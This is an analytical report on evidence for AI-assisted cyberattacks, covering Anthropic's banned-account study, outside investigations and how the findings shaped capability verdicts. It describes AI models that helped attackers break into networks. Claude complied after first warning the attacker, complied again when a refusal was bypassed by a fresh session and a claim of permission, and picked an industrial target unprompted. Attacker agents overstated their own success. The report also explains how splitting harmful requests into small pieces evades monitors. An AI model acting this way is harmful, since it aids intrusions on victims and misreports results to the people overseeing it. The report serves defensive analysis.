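Guru and colleagues removed skill from each attacker's score, to avoid partly correlating skill with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. The number of techniques an attacker used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these figures shows that each factor accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on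 average and the most skilled about 20.

The researchers inferred that the people who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. But errors in measurement also weaken correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than error. If the skill grades and the rest of the score each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.56 would show up as 0.28. Those reliabilities are hypothetical, but skill was hard for Claude to grade, because a beginner can look skilled when their agent runs expert tools, and an expert who asks for a routine script can look like a beginner.

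The researchers checked whether the ranking depended heavily on Claude's skill grades by removing skill from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the old and new rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96. This suggests that the skill grades had little effect on the ranking, but the check did not test the classifiers' scores or the investigators' judgements.

The most skilled attackers may also be missing from the data, because they may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raised this possibility in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), and thought the data probably understated what the most capable attackers were doing. The firm also wrote that AI was enabling low-skilled attackers to work at the level of far more capable ones. The correlations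 don't establish that, because a beginner can score highly for trying something alarming, whether or not it works.

### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took the rise as a sign that AI was helping attackers conduct increasingly sophisticated operations more easily. In its shorter summary, Anthropic more cautiously called it "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more threatening.

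Nearly all of the accounts above the line were medium risk. Verizon reported that less than 1% of the 793 accounts in the earlier version of the data were rated high or critical, which is at most seven accounts. So the rise reflects a shift from low to medium scores, not many new groups like GTG-1002. The shift may also have been modest. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both periods, a rise in the average of about 0.6 standard deviations would produce this change.

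Better detection alone could have the same effect. In this invented example, the attackers are the same in both periods and the company catches 20% of the low-risk ones each time, but it catches a larger share of the higher-risk ones in the second period.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Low-risk accounts caught | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Higher-risk accounts | 500 | 500 |
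| Higher-risk accounts caught | 100 (20%) | 255 (51%) |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts among those caught equals their ratio among all attackers, multiplied by the ratio of their chances of being caught. In Anthropic's data, the ratio among those caught rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, or roughly 2.5 times. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic became 2.5 times better at catching higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones, which is a lot in half a year. If it became 1.5 times better, the true mix of attackers would still have had to shift by a factor of 1.7. Some real change therefore seems likely, especially given the intrusions that Anthropic later described from the winter onwards, but the study can't show how much.

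Guru and colleagues concede that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. They also point to changes in what the attackers asked for. Account discovery, meaning the search for valid accounts inside a compromised network, rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Development of malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. But a company that gets better at detecting activity inside networks will also find more account discovery and exfiltration, so these figures don't independently confirm the trend. The changes are also fairly small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

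Anthropic changed its rules and its monitoring during the study. Anthropic (2025) announced a new section of its usage policy on attacks against computers and networks, which took effect on 15 September 2025, close to the study's midpoint. The clearer rule could have changed which accounts the company investigated and banned. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying "probes", which monitor Claude's internal activity for signs of misuse as it writes, but they arrived too late to explain most of the rise.

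More detection could also have raised the risk scores of accounts that Anthropic would have caught anyway. Verizon listed the number of detection hits among the signals Anthropic used to rate risk. If Anthropic adds classifiers, the same behaviour may set off more of them and make the account look riskier.

This problem will get worse in any follow-up study. Anthropic has used the results to update its classifiers and probes to find more of the highest-risk accounts. A repeat analysis will therefore probably find a larger share of them even if attackers have not changed. Anthropic could reduce the problem by running one fixed set of detectors over stored activity from both periods and hiding the accounts' dates from the scorers.

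### Missing users, attackers and outcomes

The study's first key finding begins with the claim that more attackers are using AI for cyber operations. The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% can't support that, because a share can rise while the number falls. To measure growth, Anthropic would need to report how many hacking accounts it found in each period, and preferably how many users Claude had, so that readers could adjust for the growth of the service.

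Anthropic's published totals of banned accounts don't fill the gap, because they cover bans for every reason, including use from unsupported countries, and have no separate figure for hacking. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million for the second half, and in July Anthropic put the figure for the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million. The totals rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but that alone doesn't show that misuse by Claude's users grew by as much.

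Anthropic also can't count the accounts it never caught. In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns of a similar gap in breach data. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches, but that doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack, because the data include only attacks that succeeded and that somebody noticed and reported. Similarly, 6.5% of the selected banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement, but the share among all attackers who use Claude could be much higher or lower.

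The most serious gap for judging offensive capability is in the data on outcomes. The impact part of the score mixes harm that happened with harm that could have happened, and the researchers don't say how many of the 832 accounts were used to break into anything. A table of attempts and successes for each technique would be far more useful than the average score, even if Anthropic could fill it in for only a quarter of the accounts.

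Anthropic also did every stage of the work itself. Its systems and staff found the accounts, chose the sample, summarised the activity and scored the results, and its model graded the attackers' skill. Outside analysts could score a random sample of anonymised summaries without seeing Anthropic's scores. If the two sets of scores agreed closely, readers would have much better reason to trust the rest of the results.

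### What Verizon took from the data

Verizon published its report on 19 May 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's study. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches and draws on nearly a hundred contributors, but its use of Anthropic's figures is not outside confirmation of them. Anthropic supplied the 793 accounts, which ran from March 2025 to February 2026, and had already classified their techniques and rated their risk. Verizon found a median of about 15 techniques per account, and Anthropic's study found 16. Similar medians were to be expected, because the two reports describe largely the same accounts.

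Verizon lists Anthropic as a contributor and says it tries to discuss its findings with the partners that supplied the data. That is a sensible way to avoid misreading it, but Verizon did not choose the accounts or redo the classification.

Verizon added an analysis of how unusual each technique was, counting the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

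These statistics support what OpenAI and Anthropic found in their case reports, but they can't rule out new techniques. Anthropic sorted the observed methods into ATT&CK's existing entries, so a new method would have been recorded under the closest entry or left out. Verizon acknowledges that "rare" in its analysis means uncommon within the catalogue, not novel.

Verizon's most independent contribution was to compare Anthropic's accounts with its own breach records. Phishing made up 44% of the network-entry techniques that attackers sought AI help with, but its share of the ways into breached organisations had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggested that AI might not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data. That is a reasonable reading, though the number of successful phishing attacks could still be growing if other ways in are growing too. Verizon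 also noted that it doesn't measure fraud against individuals, where fluent AI-written messages may help criminals more.

Exploitation of software flaws grew from 20% to 31% of breaches and became the most common way in. Mishcon de Reya cited this as wider support for the trend in Anthropic's data. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), encouraged a similar reading by describing the 31% as happening "in an AI world". But the growth in exploitation doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI. Verizon's main analysis also covers breaches only up to 31 October 2025, so it misses most of the half-year in which Anthropic's scores rose.

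## Evidence from victims, investigators and other outsiders

Verizon's breach records could test Anthropic's figures only indirectly. Other outsiders have found more direct evidence, mostly in files that attackers left exposed. This evidence confirms, without relying on an AI company's word, that commercial models did much of the technical work in some real break-ins. It can't show how common such break-ins are, because investigators who can examine only a victim's computers usually can't tell whether a person or a model chose the commands.

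### Microsoft's assessment in March 2026

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft*, published on 6 March 2026, described AI mainly as a way for hackers to work faster. Hackers used language models to draft phishing messages, fix malware and summarise stolen data, while people chose the targets and decided what to deploy. Inside a victim's network, models helped hackers interpret what they found and choose which machine to move to next, but did not automate the move. Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents but no large-scale use, and it attributed this mostly to unreliability and operational constraints.

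Its most detailed examples were North Korean. Jasper Sleet, part of the country's IT-worker scheme, used a face-swapping app to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents. Coral Sleet used AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware. Microsoft found green ticks, red crosses and conversational comments in Coral Sleet's code, which it took as signs that a model had helped write it.

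Microsoft could collect that code without an AI developer's help. For many of its other claims, it did not explain how it knew that hackers had used AI. One of its claims, that Emerald Sleet used AI to research a known Windows flaw, came from Microsoft's work with OpenAI, so it can't serve as an outside check on OpenAI.

Microsoft's finding about agents was also soon out of date. Microsoft later dated one Russian group's AI-assisted operations to February 2026, the month before the study appeared. Either it did not yet know about them or it did not count them as large-scale use. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reported that hackers were using AI at every stage of an attack, but that could be true even if they used it in only a few attacks.

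### The hotel Wi-Fi attacks

Anthropic calls the Russian group GTG-20006, and Microsoft calls it Storm-2945. Outsiders reported its hotel attacks before either company did. The security firm ReliaQuest reported on them on 23 July 2026. On 27 July, ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) warned that attackers were taking over Wi-Fi equipment at hotels and conference centres in the United States, India and Saudi Arabia, and sending guests to fake login pages. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) followed on 31 July, and Anthropic published its account in September.

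| Finding | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers redirected hotel guests' traffic and offered them malware | Reports it from its own investigation | Reports it from its own investigation |
| The malware stopped Windows from updating its malware definitions | Found in the code | Also reported |
| How the hackers got into the hotel networks | Still investigating | Stolen administrator credentials at three or more Wi-Fi vendors |
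| Link to Midnight Blizzard | Its own comparison with earlier attacks | Consistent with public reporting |
| AI helped with the operations | Yes, with little detail | Yes, with a detailed account |
| Agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Saw rapid changes but did not credit agents | Asserted |
| Thefts of drone technology and North African records | Not reported | Asserted |

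The two accounts of the malware are consistent. Microsoft found a spying program that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes CloudSyncSvc. Anthropic could have taken such details from Microsoft's report, but it also answered a question Microsoft had left open. Microsoft had noticed similar equipment and management systems across the affected networks, and suspected that the hackers had reached a service the venues shared. The compromised vendors that Anthropic later described match that suspicion.

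The companies' agreement about the use of AI is weaker evidence. Microsoft did not specify which part of the operations AI had supported or how it knew. It thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so some of its knowledge may have come from their logs. Microsoft's own published evidence is a password-stealing program whose code comments explain each decision, including those meant to avoid particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft concluded only that the program's author might have used AI. The group's rapid changes to its malware don't show whether it used AI either, as ReversingLabs acknowledged about its own samples.

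Microsoft's and Anthropic's attributions are also not independent of each other. Microsoft compared the phishing methods, email theft and victims with those of an earlier Midnight Blizzard subgroup, while Anthropic relied partly on public reporting. According to CPO Magazine, ReliaQuest had linked a similar campaign to APT28, which belongs to a different Russian intelligence agency. Microsoft acknowledged similarities to an APT28 operation it had exposed in April, but judged that a different group was responsible.

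### More than 600 firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026) described a campaign by a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one criminal or a small group. In just over five weeks, the attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control who can connect to an organisation's network. Amazon's investigators found a publicly accessible server on which the attacker had left source code, AI-generated attack plans and victims' configuration files.

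The attacker got into the firewalls with weak and reused passwords, then used credentials stored on the firewalls to enter the networks behind them. At several organisations, the attacker copied complete databases of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack.

Models from at least two companies, which Amazon did not name, wrote the plans, the reports and many of the tools. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working credentials, and asked how to reach more machines.

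The campaign often failed when the easiest methods didn't work. The attacker's notes recorded patched software, closed ports and exploits that did not suit the target's operating system. Amazon found the models' commands technically accurate, but the attacker could not repair a failed exploit or adapt when conditions differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

This case comes closer than any of Anthropic's to showing that AI can replace skill. Amazon rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium and thought a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. But the case supports only part of Anthropic's claim about sophisticated attacks, because the campaign was very wide but not sophisticated.

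The count of 600 firewalls is also a poor measure of uplift, because it depends heavily on how many organisations had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and an ordinary script can try passwords. The thefts inside the networks and the number of custom tools are better evidence. But Amazon judged the attacker's skill from the same files that contained the AI's work, so it had no separate record of what the attacker could do alone.

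Fixed Intel notes that a security blog, Cyber and Ramen, also reported on the campaign. If the blog and Amazon examined the same exposed files, the blog's report is a check on Amazon's interpretation but not a second source of evidence.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found a larger breach while searching the internet for traces of hacker activity. The publicly available material it found included long conversations between an attacker and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. SC Media reported that the attacker stole nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with voter lists, civil registry files and employees'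 credentials.

Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on Mexican government networks, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. Anthropic's September report covers the same months, but the breach is not among the five intrusion operations it describes. Outsiders can therefore find serious cases that a developer's report omits.

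Gambit asked Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, to examine the part of the campaign that hit Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, most of them AI-generated scripts. Claude planned the intrusion and built and ran most of the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker collected. One of Claude's scripts had 17,000 lines and 49 modules for work inside a network, and Claude kept improving it as parts failed.

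While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected the network to industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no interest in such equipment and little knowledge of it, but Claude identified the server as an important target. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

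Claude's handling of the server is some of the best outside evidence for what Anthropic calls depth, because Claude supplied knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked. Claude recognised the server as a dangerous target but failed to get in. Dragos found no new techniques, but thought Claude had cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours.

Outsiders disagree about how to classify the case. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, lists it under the lightest form of AI use, in which a person has a model write something and deploys it by hand. Check Point called AI "the operational core of the attack". Dragos examined the scripts itself, and its account is much closer to Check Point's, so Sophos has probably understated what Claude did.

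OpenAI's response is also hard to reconcile with Dragos' findings. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply, but Dragos found that GPT models had done substantial analysis. Both accounts could be true if the models refused openly hostile requests but processed files that looked like ordinary data.

Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Their denials are stronger evidence about the size of the theft than about AI's role. The attacker's files can show what Claude did, but the agencies are better placed to know whether the stolen records were genuine and current. However, they also have an obvious reason to deny losing them.

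### Agents on a device in a customer's network

In May 2026, Sophos found a rogue device running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network. An attacker, whom Sophos calls STAC6994, ran them through Cursor, an AI coding tool, and at least one agent used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents read published security research, turned the techniques into tools and tested them against security products on separate virtual machines, with one unprotected machine as a control. They produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection.

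Sophos found an attacker using AI agents to repeatedly test and rebuild malware, and estimated that this took days instead of weeks. A person still reviewed the results, and the attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data. The case independently supports part of Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, a different attacker that used agents for the same cycle.

In their notes, the agents reported almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos' analysts found that the evidence did not fully support this. An AI company that reads only an attacker's logs could easily repeat such claims, whereas a security company can test the tools against its own product.

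Gambit's later investigations also recorded useful work and mistakes. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code against six organisations in late June 2026. At one victim, Claude ranked the databases by importance and prepared copies for theft. At another, it identified a live system and refused to continue without confirmed authorisation. The operator opened a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude complied.

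At an Australian energy utility, Claude edited a firewall's configuration, and the firewall then became unreachable. This is the kind of unpredictable behaviour that BushidoToken thought would deter the best ransomware crews.

In another Gambit case, eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* concluded that experienced criminals were using agents to skip slow manual work, not being replaced by them. The FortiGate attacker was less skilled, so the two cases point to different kinds of uplift, though neither shows which kind is more common.

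Investigators found the FortiGate and Mexican cases because the attackers left their files exposed, and the STAC6994 case because the attacker left a device where Sophos could examine it. Careful attackers leave less behind, so cases found this way probably under-represent the most skilled groups.

### Why a victim's logs rarely reveal AI

A typical log on a victim's computer records a command, the account that ran it, the time and sometimes the address it came from. The entry looks the same whether a person typed the command or an agent on the attacker's machine sent it. The model's reasoning and the attacker's instructions stay on the attacker's machine or the AI company's servers. Agents also use the same software as people. Amazon warned that the FortiGate attacker's open-source tools are common among legitimate security testers, so finding them proves little.

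AI leaves some clues. Investigators may find wordy comments in a script, and Gambit found labels and descriptions of reconnaissance that AI-assisted attackers had left in victims' systems. But comments only show how someone wrote a program, which doesn't establish who ran it, and attackers can delete them. A rapid series of commands could come from an agent or an ordinary script. Malware that queries a model, such as the program CERT-UA found, is easier to recognise because it connects to an AI service.

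Sophos concluded that in many incidents it cannot see AI use in its data, and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any vendor can prove. A security company stands to gain from that conclusion, but the conclusion follows from what the logs contain.

Let *v* be the chance that investigators find a sign of AI in an intrusion that involved it. If they never mistake human work for AI, then finding no sign changes the odds that the attacker used AI as follows:

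odds after = odds before × (1 − *v*)

Suppose *v* is 5% for an investigator with ordinary logs. If that investigator finds no sign of AI, someone who started at even odds should still think there is a 49% chance that the attacker used it. If the investigator had the attacker's own server and *v* were 90%, finding nothing would cut the chance to 9%. These values are invented, but they show why a responder's failure to find AI is weak evidence that the attacker didn't use it, unless the responder had unusually good data.

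### What responders and agencies have reported

Mandiant saw attackers gaining productivity from AI in 2025, but did not consider it the year in which breaches became the direct result of AI. In early 2026, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), knew of no attacks on French organisations that had used AI. It also had not itself identified an AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack alone. However, it thought AI could plausibly increase the quality and number of attacks, particularly on poorly secured systems, the kind on which the FortiGate attacker succeeded.

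Sophos similarly wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had confirmed fully autonomous intrusion campaigns at scale. It cited a ransomware report in which the security firm GuidePoint called fears of autonomous "ransom-bots" overstated. Another firm, Recorded Future, had found no confirmed malware that carried its own model and ran it on a victim's computer.

These are judgements about different questions, not counts of breaches with and without AI. An attacker can use AI heavily without running a fully autonomous campaign, as in the Mexican case. ANSSI's statement about French victims also depends on how well the agency can detect attackers' use of AI. Anthropic later reported that someone had used a stolen AI key in attacks that included compromising a French retail chain.

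Responders can notice changes in breaches as a whole much more easily. If AI had greatly increased the number of intrusions or the damage they did, Mandiant could have seen this without knowing whether a person or an AI typed the commands. Its judgement is therefore fairly good evidence that AI had not transformed breaches in 2025, but poor evidence that few attackers used AI. The judgement also predates most of the activity in Anthropic's September report.

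Data on how attackers first gain entry provide a limited check of this kind. According to Sophos, email phishing fell to 6% of initial infections in Mandiant's latest data, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Fluent AI-written emails had evidently not made email the main method of entry. But attackers can also use AI to imitate voices, and the figures don't show how many of the calls used it.

### How independent is the corroboration?

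Security companies have their own reasons to emphasise AI. Gambit released its Mexican findings alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding. Microsoft recommended several of its own products in its March study, and Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concluded that utilities need more monitoring. These interests are a reason to separate a company's evidence from its advice. Dragos also criticised the fear and hype about AI attacks on infrastructure, which makes its account of Claude's role somewhat more credible.

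| Case | Evidence from outside the AI developer | Corroboration of AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| FortiGate break-ins | Files on the attacker's server | Independent |
| Mexican government breach | The attacker's conversations and scripts, examined by two firms | Independent, though agencies dispute the breach |
| STAC6994 | A device in a Sophos customer's network | Independent |
| GTG-20006's hotel attacks | Malware, servers and compromised networks | Partial |
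| Microsoft's March 2026 study | Malware code and hacker tracking, with some evidence shared by OpenAI | Partial |
| GTG-1002 | None in these outside reports | Repetition |

GTG-1002 is the most widely cited case of an AI-run attack, but the outside reports on it add nothing to Anthropic's evidence. Sophos cited Anthropic's report for the figure that Claude had automated 80–90% of the campaign, and called the case anomalous rather than part of a trend. The independent cases make Anthropic's account more plausible, since they show other attackers handing similar work to models, but they can't confirm the 80–90% figure. If one of GTG-1002's victims let an outside investigator compare its records with Anthropic's logs, the comparison would at least show whether the commands Claude reported running had worked.

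## How the reports entered capability verdicts and policy

Threat intelligence reports have clearly influenced how AI companies protect their models, but have had much less influence on how they judge the models' abilities. In the system cards they publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, OpenAI and Anthropic have based their verdicts on hacking ability mainly on tests. This is mostly sensible, because a developer has to judge a model before hackers can use it. But a real attack can show that a verdict underestimated the model, and the companies could use their threat reports to find such errors much more than they do.

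### OpenAI's first "High" model

OpenAI published its first five hacking cases in February 2024 and described them as consistent with expert tests of GPT-4. It also wanted to learn from the most sophisticated hackers because their habits might later spread to others. By 2026 it was still using misuse cases to improve its safeguards, but it cited none when it raised its verdict on its models' hacking ability.

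OpenAI reaches its capability verdicts under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous abilities and matching safeguards to them. It rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up. The model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

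In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High cyber capability but expected its models to get there soon. It reached the same verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, its models' scores rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In its October threat report, OpenAI had found no new offensive capabilities among the hackers it banned. If it had relied on that finding, it would have been slower to see that its models were approaching High.

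The change came on 5 February 2026 with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests:

- On professional capture-the-flag challenges, it matched GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On a set of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
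- In simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, against eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass.

To help decide what to test, OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It then matched a test to each skill. But OpenAI does not say that AI played a part in any of those attacks, and it names no case of AI misuse in the card.

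OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt the model, and that they contained less clutter than a network people have used for years. The security firm Irregular also gave the model a harder set of multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI concluded that a model must do well on all three of OpenAI's own tests to count as High, but that doing well on them doesn't prove that a model is High.

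Evidence from real intrusions helps most where these tests are weak, because real networks are cluttered and some have defenders. Anthropic had published the GTG-1002 case almost three months earlier. The attackers used Claude, so the case couldn't have shown what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It would still have been relevant to whether an agent can carry out most of an operation outside a laboratory, which OpenAI's tests left partly open.

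OpenAI's definition of the threat also excludes most of its own cases from the verdict. It distinguishes "frontier" operations, which are sustained campaigns with custom tools, from conventional abuse such as phishing, password theft, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. Most of the hackers in its 2024 and 2025 reports used conventional methods, as did the FortiGate attacker. A model that helped with a campaign like the FortiGate one would probably not count as High, regardless of how many firewalls the attacker got into.

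### Threat intelligence as a safeguard

OpenAI did use threat intelligence to decide how to protect the new model. The company's list of mitigations, quoted in Fortune (2026), included "enforcement pipelines including threat intelligence" alongside safety training and automated monitoring. In March, OpenAI extended the safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

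Human investigators are needed because the automated monitoring is imprecise. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitor caught 78% of risky prompts and 89% of risky answers. But only 37% of the prompts and 24% of the answers it flagged were risky, or about three false alarms for every risky answer it caught. Knowing how particular groups work should help investigators identify the real attackers.

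OpenAI's card lists "mosaic decomposition" as an under-studied risk. An attacker using this method splits a harmful project into many small requests that each look acceptable. OpenAI's investigators had already seen a Russian-speaking malware developer do this, as the company's October 2025 threat report describes. One case does not make the risk well studied, but it shows that the problem was real, and OpenAI could have started studying it with the logs from that case.

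The investigators who write Anthropic's threat reports work in its Safeguards organisation, which may help explain why their findings affect protections more than capability verdicts. After studying 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that the company was developing ways to detect agents that carry out several stages of an attack unaided. They also described new safeguards that block requests for things like ransomware in real time on the most capable models, and a verification programme that lets legitimate security workers keep using Claude for riskier tasks. Google also strengthened Gemini's refusals after it found PROMPTFLUX.

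Misuse reports are well suited to deciding which types of request to block. A company only has to know that attackers make a type of request and that answering it could do harm. It doesn't need to know how much time the answers saved attackers, which the reports rarely establish.

### Anthropic's "inflection point"

Anthropic gave misuse a larger role in an argument it made in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published on 3 October, argued that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity, because models had become useful in practice as well as in theory. It cited several kinds of evidence:

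- Claude's scores on hacking tests had risen sharply.
- In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams using language models had found previously unknown flaws in real software.
- A criminal had used Claude to build a large data-extortion scheme that, in Anthropic's view, would once have needed a whole team.
- A group that resembled Chinese state hackers had used Claude in operations against telecommunications infrastructure.

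Anthropic needed both the tests and the misuse cases for its argument. The tests showed that newer models were better than older ones under the same conditions. No misuse case can show this, because criminals can adopt a tool that is hardly improving. The cases showed that people with real targets had found uses for models already on sale, which the tests could not show because a model can do well on tests without attracting any criminals.

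Anthropic was arguing for defensive work, not giving a formal verdict. It had trained its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find and fix flaws, and wanted defenders to start using AI before attackers got further ahead. To make that case, it only had to show that the danger was growing, and did not have to establish exactly how capable Claude was.

When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 case in November, it restated the argument with more emphasis on tests. It said it had based its claim of an inflection point on evaluations showing "cyber capabilities doubling in six months", and that it had also been tracking real attacks.

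A doubling like this could come from the October post's results on a test called Cybench. Claude's success rate with ten attempts per challenge rose from 35.9% for a model released in February 2025 to 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5. That is a big improvement on one test, but the score can't double again because it can't go above 100%, and doubling it doesn't mean that an attacker using Claude could do twice as much damage. By April 2026, Anthropic's best model solved every Cybench challenge it was given on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure progress.

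### A verdict and an attack in the same month

Anthropic's verdict on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is hard to reconcile with its threat report on GTG-1002. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published at the end of September 2025, reported that expert testers thought the model "was unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had detected the GTG-1002 campaign, and in November it reported that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. The attackers had probably used an older, weaker model, since Sonnet 4.5 was not yet on sale when Anthropic detected them.

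The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, had no formal threshold for cyber capability. The company instead asked whether Claude could substantially increase the number or scale of cyber-enabled catastrophes. It tested Claude in simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, with an ordinary command line and no special framework for attacks. In five of those networks, no Claude model captured anything important. In GTG-1002's attacks, by contrast, people chose the targets, built a framework around Claude and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

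Attackers can also try many targets and keep whatever works. If an agent has a chance *p* of breaking into any one target, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting into at least one of *n* targets is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose that *p*, an agent's chance of success against each target, is 10%. A tester who saw the agent fail nine times out of ten could fairly call it unreliable. But an attacker who used it against 30 targets, about as many as GTG-1002 had, would have a 96% chance of at least one success and would expect about three. The 10% is invented, but GTG-1002 failed against most of its targets and got into a handful.

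The testers may have been right about how Claude performed in hard, realistic networks without help. But Claude could do most of the work in a real break-in, and readers could naturally have taken the testers' statement to mean that it couldn't. Anthropic may have had good reasons not to mention the case in September, since it spent ten days mapping the campaign and had victims and authorities to notify. Once a case like this is public, though, the developer should explain how it fits with the latest verdict. Otherwise readers have to work out whether the tests missed something.

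### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic based its most consequential judgement about hacking ability on testing rather than misuse. In April 2026, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations, to help them secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In the system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to what it had seen "in our testing", where the model found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. It added in a footnote that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

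Misuse could hardly have been the basis, because the model had no public users. An early version had been available inside Anthropic only since 24 February.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave more detail about the decision. Anthropic was most worried that Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a working attack and then combine several such steps into a complete attack. When Anthropic decided to restrict the model, no public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure this ability, so the company relied on having the model search for new flaws and exploit them. Two suitable tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared over the following weeks.

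| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software (CyberGym, 1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
| Building a working exploit for a given flaw (ExploitGym, 898 tasks) | 15 tasks | 157 tasks |
| Taking full control of V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code (ExploitBench, 41 flaws) | None | 21 flaws |

The gap between the models is modest for reproducing flaws but very large for exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing about fifteen public tests. It called Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development but found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear.

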